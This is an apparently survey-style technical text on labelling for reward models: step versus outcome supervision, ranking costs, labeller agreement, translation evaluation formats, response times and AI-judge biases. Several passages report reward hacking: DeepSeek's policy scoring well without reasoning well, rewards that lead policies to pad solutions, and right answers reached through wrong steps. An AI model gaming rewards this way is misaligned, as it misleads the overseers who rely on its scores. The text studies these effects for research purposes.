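The two reward models differ in final answers by about nine problems out of 1,319. The figures for wrong steps come from 200 problems per method and are much less certain. The 4.4% is an average over two raters, and it would be 0.6% if both had to find an error and 8.3% if one was enough. Because they had so few step labels, Uesato and colleagues started the step model from the outcome model, which had already been trained on 96 attempts at each training problem. The experiment therefore tested whether a few step labels improve a well-trained outcome model.

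The outcome model had learned to judge steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because no model can tell from a sound first step that a later step will go wrong. But the predictions also agreed more with the step labels at the last step, where the two labels differ only if a wrong argument reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a valid step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

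Step labels mattered more when the alternative was to check only the final answer. One policy saw only five worked examples and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. With majority voting, 19.8% of its right answers came from reasoning with a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the policy that imitated human solutions. In one case, it correctly calculated that a man uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution included the claim that there are "2 days in a day". Training the policy on the outcome model's scores instead, and choosing solutions with that model, lowered the rate to 5.5%.

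Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale and got a different result. They used models built on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset of competition problems. Their labellers, who knew the right final answer, produced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that the current step model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because these would be instructive. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions were correct, although 73% of the steps were.

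The step reward model then chose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems and reached the 78.2% given above. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 attempts each, the step model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. The outcome model scored higher than the vote only on the competition questions, and scored lower in calculus, chemistry and physics.

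These figures don't isolate the label, because the outcome model trained on different solutions, and on about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step model took the place of the human labellers. Small reward models trained on identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, with one of three labels:

- the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first error
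- the large model's verdict on the whole solution, which was correct only if every step was
- an automatic check of the final answer.

Reward models trained on step verdicts were the best at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, ahead of those trained on the automatic check, which rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The first two results are the most useful to compare because the same judge labeled the same solutions, and the labels differed only in whether they showed where the error was. This is also the closest either experiment comes to testing what a binary preference leaves out.

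Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, checking whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake. As with span labels, marking where the errors are should therefore add little time to a careful comparison. A labeller who glances at two solutions and picks the more convincing one works faster but is easier to fool.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the 2022 result of Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In their own experiments, a few step labels and many outcome labels also gave similar accuracy, but step labels gave higher accuracy once there were more of them. They say step supervision matched outcome supervision with less data in the 2022 work, while Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needed less labelling. Lightman and colleagues seem to be counting labelled solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues count the tokens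 people must write, which is 1 to 4 for a final answer and hundreds for a worked solution.

Neither experiment shows a clear advantage for step labels in training a policy. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left their solution-writing model unchanged and tested only how well the reward models chose among its solutions. Uesato and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of reward, and the final-answer error rates were almost identical, at 12.9% with the step model and 12.7% with the outcome model.

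### Estimating step labels by sampling

Few developers could afford to build another dataset like PRM800K. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd and similar projects calculate the labels instead of using human labellers. A language model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and the step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. OmegaPRM saves computation by using binary search to find the first error. It tests the middle step, then moves to the later half if some continuations succeed and to the earlier half if none do. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16.

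The share measures the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is correct. In the problem about test scores, a good model that continues from step 3 may notice the slip, add up the scores again and reach 84. On a hard problem, it may fail after a sound step. Suppose a developer samples eight continuations and marks a step as correct if at least one succeeds. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, the developer will mark the step as incorrect 43% of the time, whether or not it is sound. Sampling more continuations gives a more precise estimate of the 10% but doesn't show whether the low rate comes from a hard problem or a bad step.

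In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, one trained on labels from sampling, one on labels from an AI judge and one on labels from people. In one test, the models picked the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks. In the other, ProcessBench, they had to find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

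| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of 8 | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels scored highest on ProcessBench, with the fewest training examples. Sampling and the AI judge can be compared more directly, because both were used to label the same solutions. The human labels cover a different set of solutions, chosen to be hard to judge, and that choice may explain some of the lead.

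The errors follow the pattern the sampling calculation predicts. On school problems, where continuations usually succeed, the model trained on the Qwen team's sampled labels had the highest F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On olympiad problems, its F1 was 19.4, compared with 50.7 for the model trained on human labels. It accepted only 41% of the sound olympiad solutions, while the model trained on the AI judge's labels accepted 97%.

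When the models pick the best of eight solutions, their ranking nearly reverses, though the differences are small and no model in the table beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. This test checks only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues had people inspect solutions with right answers and found that many contained faulty steps, more often on harder problems. A model that judges steps strictly loses credit on this test for marking such solutions down. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on PRM800K found the error 38% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it 4%.

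Step scores also need to be combined differently when a model is trained on sampled labels. Each score already predicts whether the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk of failure more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked best for these models, while the product and the minimum suited models trained on human or AI-judged labels. However, using only the last score in effect turns the model back into an outcome model.

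To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which sampling and the AI judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. A model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with the AI judge's labels, and much better than one trained with labels from sampling alone. Their final 72-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger pool filtered the same way, reached an F1 of 78.3 at detecting errors, compared with 38.9 for their outcome-type reward model of the same size. When choosing the best of eight answers, the two models scored almost the same, at 69.3% and 68.9%.

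### The case against step rewards

By January 2025, DeepSeek had trained a strong reasoning model without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose only rewards came from a program that checked for a correct final answer and the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

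DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using a learned reward model on reasoning problems. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the policy learned to score well without reasoning well ("reward hacking"), and retraining the reward model in response would have required more computation and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried step reward models earlier in the project and dropped them. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right.

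The problem of defining a correct step goes back to the original experiments. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition and proposes one, under which a solution with any incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. The calculation about masks breaks that rule because it contains an incorrect step but reaches the right answer.

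DeepSeek acknowledges that the objection about reward hacking applies to outcome models as much as to step models. It applies to comparisons too. For general prompts, DeepSeek used a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage because longer use could lead to hacking. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence for checking answers by program where possible, but it gives no reason to prefer comparisons to step labels when answers can't be checked that way.

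A theoretical objection came a month later. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from whole outcomes is statistically harder at all. Their method takes a fixed set of outputs, each with only a total reward, and finds step rewards whose sums match the totals. The learned rewards then misjudge a new policy's average reward by at most a constant times

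H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of labelled outputs, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some step, in some situation, more often than the policy that wrote the data.

Surprisingly, C compares the new policy with the data at single steps. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two choices at each, the data contains random choices, and the new policy always chooses correctly. The new policy makes each correct choice twice as often as the data does, so C is 2. It produces the fully correct output about a billion times as often, and earlier analyses of outcome labels depended on this much larger ratio. Leaving out constants, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows with H³ × C, which here is 30³ × 2 = 54,000.

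The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, such as a step reward that is too high early in an output and too low later. If outputs with many different beginnings pass through the same situation and then continue in many different ways, such errors can't cancel in every combination, so some totals would be wrong. Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and to DPO, so comparisons of whole outputs can also be enough to recover step rewards.

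They also examine labels estimated by sampling. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success leads to the same best policy as the true reward, but rewarding it by the chance of success itself can lead to a worse one. For example, under the second reward, a ten-step solution with a 90% chance of success after every step earns a total of 9, while a five-step solution that reaches certainty earns at most 5, so the policy learns to pad its solutions with extra steps.

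### Replies, and the position in 2026

The theorem's main condition fails for ordinary language models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token extends the text so far, the final situation contains the whole output. Two different beginnings therefore never lead to the same situation, so C becomes as large as the billion in the example and the guarantee loses its advantage. The guarantee might still be a fair guide if a network treats different texts alike when they have reached the same point in a proof, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

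The factor of H³ may also hide a real disadvantage of outcome labels. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a game much like the one above, in which the learner sees only a random verdict of success or failure whose average reflects the total reward. In a ten-step game, correcting one step changes the average verdict by a tenth as much as it would if an equally noisy verdict judged that step alone, so detecting the change takes about a hundred times as many outputs. Outcome labels can therefore avoid exponential growth and still be far less informative per output.

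The theorem covers only data collected in advance, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone under certain conditions. However, the paper also identifies a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and per-step feedback.

Several projects keep the automatic check and add step scores to it. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to use step reward models, which can be biased and open to hacking, without giving up the reliability of verified answers. PRIME, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates the reward model on the policy's newest outputs. This removes the separate labelling stage, but the developer still has to maintain a second model.

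*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to clean noisy sampled labels by combining them with the reward model's own confidence during training. It reports gains of up to 27 points in average F1 for judging steps over models trained on the noisy labels.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and uses no step labels in training. A reward model reasons about a solution, judges each step and then the whole solution, and is rewarded only for the final judgment. Its step judgments improve if it needs to follow the steps to predict the outcome. The method deliberately uses an effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed by accident in 2022, and it has the same weakness, because a model that can recognise a right answer directly does not need to check the reasoning.

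Human step labels have thus become rare, and they are valuable mostly as a standard for testing cheaper labels. According to the August 2026 survey that describes PRIME, the central difficulty is still getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work, and automatic labels can be worse than human and AI-judged ones. Step labels are needed most for proofs, legal arguments and other reasoning with no answer to check, but people also find this reasoning the hardest to divide into steps and judge for correctness.

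## What richer labels cost people in time and agreement

Pair equivalents measure how much information a ranking gives a reward model, but developers pay labellers for their time. A ranking of nine outputs carries about 12.3 times as much information as one comparison, so it provides more information per dollar only if it takes less than 12.3 times as long. That figure assumes people rank nine outputs as carefully as they compare two.

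### Reading time and deciding time

Suppose a labeller needs r seconds to read an output and d seconds to decide which of two outputs is better. A binary comparison then takes 2r + d seconds. To rank K outputs, the labeller reads each one once and sorts them. There are K! possible orders, where K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1, and a decision between two outputs can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Sorting therefore takes about log₂(K!) decisions, which is 4.6 for four outputs and 18.5 for nine. The time per pair equivalent is

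(K × r + log₂(K!) × d) / (2(K − H)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The table applies this to long outputs that are easy to tell apart and to short ones that are hard to tell apart. The reading and deciding times are illustrations, not measurements.

| Seconds per output and per decision | Binary comparisons | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to read, 20 to decide | 140 | 87 | 74 |
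| 10 to read, 40 to decide | 60 | 58 | 67 |

Rankings require less reading per pair equivalent than binary comparisons, but more decisions. A labeller who compares separate pairs reads two outputs per pair equivalent, while one who ranks nine outputs reads only 0.73. But a decision in a separate comparison is worth a full pair equivalent, while a decision made while sorting is worth 0.84 with four outputs and 0.67 with nine. Ranking nine outputs is therefore faster than ranking four only if a decision takes no longer than reading one output, and it is slower than binary comparisons once a decision takes more than about 2.6 times as long as reading. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, which loses some information, the second row becomes 60, 62 and 77, and binary comparisons take the least time.

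The formula underestimates the time long lists take because it assumes that labellers remember every output after one reading. If they spend 15 seconds rereading at each decision, the time for a ranking of nine in the first row rises from 74 to 96 seconds per pair equivalent. That is more than the 87 seconds for a ranking of four that labellers can remember without rereading.

Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's labellers score each output from 1 to 7 and answer a list of yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the set. This probably made ranking faster, because the labellers already knew roughly where each output belonged, but the scoring itself took time.

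Detailed questions can be quick to answer once someone has read the text. For *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three people each judged 104 sets of three explanations. They rated every explanation on eight qualities, ranked the three and gave a reason, which makes 26 questions per set. Each person took 7 to 10 hours, or 4 to 6 minutes per set including the reading. Marking passages added only 9% to the time CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers spent on a comparison.

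### How many outputs a person can rank

People can rank about seven things at once, according to a common rule of thumb. Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) tested group size in *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort 40 squares by size. The workers saw the squares in groups of 5, 10 or 20, and a majority vote over at least five judgments decided the order of each pair.

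The final order was perfect with groups of 5 and 10 squares, so accuracy did not drop at seven, but workers were less willing to sort larger groups. The job took about 0.3 hours with groups of 5 and more than an hour with groups of 10. The researchers abandoned the groups of 20 after several hours because too few people would do them. Every task paid one cent regardless of size, so workers may have refused because the pay was too low, rather than because 20 squares are too many to sort.

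Squares are easier to rank than essays. People can see ten squares at a glance, and majority votes hide individual mistakes, whereas ten essays take a long time to read and usually get one labeller. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) states that workers typically rank less accurately when they have to compare many items at a time. A developer can check this for a particular task by showing the same two outputs to some labellers in a long list and to others as a pair. The list is too long if labellers agree less about those two outputs when they see them in the list.

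Marcus and colleagues also had workers rate each square on a seven-point scale. Ordering the squares by average rating gave a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.78, so about 89% of pairs were right. Direct sorting got 100% right but needed far more tasks. Marcus and colleagues propose using ratings for a rough order, then directly sorting the items whose ratings are too close to separate. People labeling a preference dataset could do the same, directly comparing only the outputs that are hard to tell apart.

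### Slips, habits and fatigue

Suppose a labeller misses a false claim in a well-written output and ranks that output first when it belongs last. In a binary comparison, the mistake produces one wrong label. In a ranking of four, it reverses three of the six implied pairs, and in a ranking of nine, it reverses eight of the 36. All eight wrong pairs favour the same output, and nothing else in the ranking contradicts them.

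Pair equivalents already allow for ordinary slips of this kind, because in the Plackett–Luce model, when a labeller overrates an output, that output gains on all the others at once. The model doesn't allow for a labeller who reads the scale upside down, which reverses all 36 pairs, or who submits the list in its original order.

Correlated errors also affect testing. A thousand rankings of nine outputs contain 36,000 pairs, but error bars calculated as if those pairs were independent will be too narrow. However, a second ranking of the same outputs makes a slip easy to find. If two labellers disagree on eight pairs and all eight involve the same output, someone should reread that output.

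Some workers favour one side of the screen. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) tested for this bias among 346 people who had made 8,000 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. It flagged six, four who favoured the left and two who favoured the right. One had chosen the left text in all five of their comparisons, but in a group that size this could have happened by chance. There was less doubt about a worker in a dataset of image comparisons, who had chosen the left image 96 times out of 96.

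Shuffling the positions turns this habit from a bias into noise. Shuffling protects binary comparisons better than rankings, because a careless binary comparison adds one random pair to the data, while a careless ranking of nine responses adds 36.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Marcus and colleagues found that workers who did more image-matching tasks were slightly more accurate, though the amount of work explained less than 3% of the differences in accuracy. People who found the task difficult may have left early. In *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026), annotators reported boredom with long tasks, and eight in ten preferred 50 images to 10, 30 or 100. Six of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey called the work repetitive. Boredom could plausibly cause errors, but neither survey measured accuracy.

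### How far labellers agree

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's training labellers partly for how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' rankings. These labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test and used only for evaluation, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce unusually high agreement, though it also tested other things, such as whether candidates noticed sensitive content.

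Two people who guess agree on half of all pairs, so 72.6% agreement is 0.45 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. This scale matches Kendall's tau if there are no ties. Two of the three people who ranked explanations reached 0.42 on it, but all three together reached only 0.167. If 0.167 is the average over the three possible pairs of people, they put two explanations in the same order about 58% of the time.

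People also disagree when they give ratings. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) collected 20,962 ratings of chatbot conversations from 109 workers. Their average agreement was 0.436 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.327 in an older dataset rated on the same qualities. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers judged 900 outputs from AI assistants, and a typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320.

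Volunteers in the OpenAssistant project, which produced a public dataset of chats, disagreed enough that its developers collected several rankings of each set of replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged the messages. They ranked replies, mostly written by other volunteers, by dragging them into order on the screen. The developers then merged the rankings of each set into one using a voting rule called Tideman's method.

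The method counts how many people prefer each reply to each other reply, and accepts these majority preferences from the strongest to the weakest. It skips any that would complete a circle. Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies:

- Four choose the order A, B, C.
- Three choose B, C, A.
- Two choose C, A, B.

Seven of the nine volunteers prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A. The method accepts the first two preferences and skips the third, so the merged order is A, B, C, which places A above C even though most volunteers prefer C to A.

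A merged order suits a project that wants to publish one ranking. For training a reward model, though, merging discards the split votes that the Bradley–Terry loss uses to infer how much rewards differ. A model trained on all nine rankings would learn that A and C are close, while the merged ranking records only that A beat C.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Two labellers may disagree because one missed an error or because they want different things from an answer. Their rate of agreement doesn't distinguish these causes, but a developer can separate them by giving some labellers the same pair twice, with enough time in between that they forget it.

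Suppose labellers repeat their own verdict on 82% of pairs and match other people's verdicts on 73%. If each labeller has a settled opinion on every pair and occasionally clicks the other output by mistake, repeating 82% of verdicts means that 10% of clicks are mistakes. Two labellers who shared every opinion would then agree on 82% of pairs, so if they agree on only 73%, they must hold opposite opinions on about 14%. Real labellers may be less consistent than this, since people in the small test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their verdicts.

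Clearer instructions and second readings reduce disagreement caused by slips, but disagreement caused by differences of opinion requires either more people or a rule that settles the question. For example, OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. Such a rule raises agreement because labellers apply the developer's opinion instead of their own.

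People can also agree to some extent on a question that has no correct answer. Marcus and colleagues asked workers to sort 27 pictures, mostly of animals, by how much each subject "belongs on Saturn". The workers agreed less than they did about the animals' size, but more than they would have by answering at random.

Another remedy is to estimate how reliable each labeller is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) compared methods for doing this on simulated comparisons. Methods that estimate each labeller's competence did best when the data was dense enough to support the extra estimates. In one set of tests, 25,000 comparisons were spread across 500 to 8,000 labellers, so the average number per labeller ranged from 50 down to about three.

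These methods carry a risk in preference training. The simulations included adversarial workers, whose choices tend to contradict the true order. A careful labeller who prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones can produce the same pattern. A method that assumes one true order may ignore that person's labels, or even reverse them.

Labels can be useful even when labellers often disagree, because some of the disagreement comes from comparing items that are nearly equal. If 60% of people prefer A to B, two labellers agree only 52% of the time, yet a hundred labels show fairly precisely that A is slightly better. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) points out that when two emotional words are nearly equal, people split their votes and the words rightly get similar scores. The paper therefore measures reliability by dividing the labels into two random halves, scoring the words separately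 from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores.

Averaging also makes ratings more reliable. If individual ratings have a reliability of 0.436 and people's errors are independent, the average of five ratings has a reliability of about 0.79. Training a reward model on many comparable outputs with one label each has a similar effect. This may be why CH-Wang and colleagues' span labels could be useful even though labellers rarely marked the same passages. Averaging can't remove an error that most labellers share, such as a preference for longer answers.

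### What machine translation learned about scores and marks

Researchers in machine translation compared label formats long before preference training existed. They have done this mainly through WMT, an annual campaign in which people evaluate competing translation systems. It began in 2006 with five-point ratings, made rankings its official method in 2008, and replaced them with scores from 0 to 100 in 2017.

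*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) attributes the last change to two findings. Raters were more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one, and their fluency scores closely followed their scores for accuracy of meaning. Both findings compare one kind of score with another, so they don't show that scores are better than rankings.

Freitag and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of the format from the effect of who judges. They used the WMT 2020 test sets for English to German (1,418 short segments) and Chinese to English (2,000), and evaluated ten sets of translations for each language pair, some by people and the rest by machines. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the segments from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked each error in the text and gave it a category and a severity. A major error normally counted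 for 5 penalty points and a minor one for 1.

Good judges should put the human translations at the top:

| Format | Judges | Places of the human translations, English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT score, 0 to 100 | Researchers and translators for German, crowd workers for Chinese | 1st, 4th and 10th | 9th of 9 (only one judged) |
| Score, 0 to 6 | Crowd workers | 1st, 2nd and 5th | 2nd and 7th |
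| Score, 0 to 6 | Professional translators | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 2nd |
| Marked errors | Professional translators | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 2nd |

Replacing crowd workers with professionals changed the result more than replacing scores with marks did. The professionals also judged each segment three times, while the crowd judged it once, but each average covers more than a thousand segments, so the extra ratings probably don't explain the whole difference. This is a reason to consider spending a labelling budget on better judges before a more detailed form.

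Freitag and colleagues argue that marks are still necessary when systems are close in quality. Their example is two Chinese–English systems that differ by only 0.04 in the professionals' scores and by more in error points. But the two scales have different units. As a share of the range between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is 29% in the professionals' scores and 35% in error points, so the marks separate the two systems only slightly better.

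For individual segments, the professionals' scores and marks had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two methods put two translations in the same order about three quarters of the time. Agreement on segments matters more for preference training than agreement on whole systems, because a reward model learns from individual outputs.

Marking errors improved agreement between raters. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English from the same experiment, significantly better than agreement on scores. Translators can check each phrase against the source text, so this result should carry over better to labels about facts than to labels about tone or relevance.

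Even trained professionals differed in strictness. For Chinese–English, the strictest rater gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst machine systems. Freitag and colleagues kept this from distorting the results by having each rater judge all ten translations of a document. Ratings and span labels need an arrangement like this. In binary comparisons and rankings, one person already judges all the outputs, so their strictness cancels out.

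In the experiment, Freitag and colleagues also found that, with 900 ratings per system, rating three consecutive sentences in each of many documents gave more accurate results than rating longer stretches of fewer documents. The harder language pair needed about four times as many ratings to reach the same accuracy, 3,720 per system compared with 951.

### Best–worst choices and rating scales

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared two annotation formats on the same 3,207 English words and short phrases. In one, workers rated how positive each term was from −4 to 4. In the other, they saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative, which gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. Each format got about 64,000 annotations.

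Ratings were unstable even for single words. When workers rated the same term again minutes or days later, they changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes were more common after longer gaps. The researchers measured each format's reliability by correlating the rankings from two random halves of its annotations. Ratings scored 0.95, while best–worst choices scored 0.98 and reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

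That advantage may disappear if we measure time instead of counting annotations. A best–worst annotation requires reading four items and making four decisions to find the best and worst. In the cost model above, it takes four times as long as rating one item, if a rating counts as one decision. Thirty per cent as many annotations would then take 20% longer in total than the ratings.

In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), a best–worst task took 30 to 40 seconds, and ranking 60 expressions took about 2.5 to 3 hours with one vote on each of 326 tasks. Labelling the expressions directly seems to have been at least five times as fast but more mentally demanding.

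The case for comparison is stronger when items are difficult to judge. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", best–worst choices had a reliability of 0.79 and ratings only 0.17. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more labels, it would take about 18 times as many ratings to reach 0.79, far more than the difference in time could offset. There were only 83 such phrases, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that people find it easier to compare a difficult item with others than to place it on a scale, and long outputs are also difficult to judge.

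A developer who trains a reward model on best–worst labels should still use only the three pairs that the best output wins, which is the usual precaution with partial rankings.

### Response time as a free signal

Labelling software can time each choice without asking the labeller another question. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Response time could therefore supply some of the information in a strength label without requiring labellers to use a rating scale the same way.

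The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version that starts at 0, moves at an average speed equal to the difference in reward, and fluctuates randomly. The labeller chooses one output when the total reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½. With these thresholds, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the average times are:

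| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better output | Average deciding time, compared with equal outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Response times help most when choices reveal little about the size of the reward difference. As that difference grows from 3 to 6, people's choices hardly change, but their deciding time falls by almost half. If each choice counts as ½ or −½, the average choice divided by the average time equals the reward difference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model shown only binary labels from a new kind of person can't always adapt to that person's rewards, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The result assumes that several labellers share exactly the same rewards.

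Two papers from 2025 try to rely less on an exact model of response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* designs a loss in which small errors in that model don't bias the rewards. *ResponseRank* uses response times as evidence of preference strength without estimating their full distribution. It also cites findings that response times often correlate with the value differences that models learn from binary choices alone.

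Long texts make it much harder to infer the strength of a preference from response time. If labellers take 20 seconds to decide between outputs with equal rewards, a reward difference of 3 cuts this to 12. But if they also spend 60 seconds reading each output, the total time falls by only 6%, from 140 seconds to 132. A slightly longer output or a short interruption could easily hide that difference. Software would have to time reading and deciding separately, for example by hiding the choice buttons until the labeller has finished both outputs, but many people would still decide while reading.

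Careless labellers are also fast. A loss that treats fast choices as strong preferences would give the most influence to labels from someone who always clicks the left output without reading. A developer would need to remove such labellers before using response times.

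## Rankings and detailed labels from AI judges

Ranking saves people time because they read each output once instead of rereading it for every comparison. That saving matters much less when an AI judge gives the labels, since *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) puts the cost of an AI judge orders of magnitude below a person's. A developer can afford to have the judge compare every pair separately, and fatigue won't make the later labels worse. But one judge's biases recur across all its labels, so they don't average out the way the differing tastes of many people partly do.

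Suppose a judge adds 1 to the reward of any output with bullet points. Given two equally good outputs, it picks the one with bullet points 73% of the time, and collecting more labels only measures that rate more precisely. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone can't separate this bias from real quality, because a fair judge would give the same labels if bullet points did make outputs better. Rankings from the same judge don't help, since they reflect the same inflated rewards. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels on a sample, or an assumption about the size of the bias. Biases also differ between judges. Of the fifteen that the paper tested, cheap ones strongly favoured wordier outputs and frontier ones did not.

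A judge's bias toward whichever output comes first is easier to correct, because the developer controls the order and can cancel the bias by showing each pair in both orders.

### The datasets that made AI rankings common

Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, made AI rankings widely available. UltraFeedback has GPT-4 scores for several qualities, which let developers rank the four outputs for each prompt. Nectar has a ranking of seven outputs for each prompt, which implies 21 pairs and carries about as much information as 8.8 independent comparisons. The developers of Starling trained their reward model on Nectar with the Plackett–Luce loss.

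In one table of *RewardBench* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model averages 68.8 over seven scores. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback, averages 67.9, and GPT-4 Turbo, judging directly, averages 70.2. The two reward models differ in size and training data, so the gap between them doesn't show whether rankings or scores make better labels.

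### Three ways to get a ranking

A developer can rank outputs with an AI judge by asking it to order them all in one prompt, to compare every pair, or to give each output a score to sort by.

| Method | Calls for 4 outputs | Calls for 8 outputs | Outputs read, for 4 and 8 | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 4 and 8 | Position bias |
| Every pair, once | 6 | 28 | 12 and 56 | Position bias, circles |
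| Every pair, in both orders | 12 | 56 | 24 and 112 | Circles |
| One score per output | 4 | 8 | 4 and 8 | Ties |

Position bias is harder to remove from a long list than from a pair. A pair has two orders, but four outputs have 24 and eight have 40,320, so a developer can average over only a few of a long list's orders. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, shuffles four outputs before the judge ranks them, then gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

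Judging outputs in pairs requires a further step to combine the verdicts. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) compares all pairs and computes Elo ratings from the results. For developers who want only the best output, *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons. It keeps the current winner and compares it with each remaining output in turn, which takes three calls for four outputs and seven for eight.

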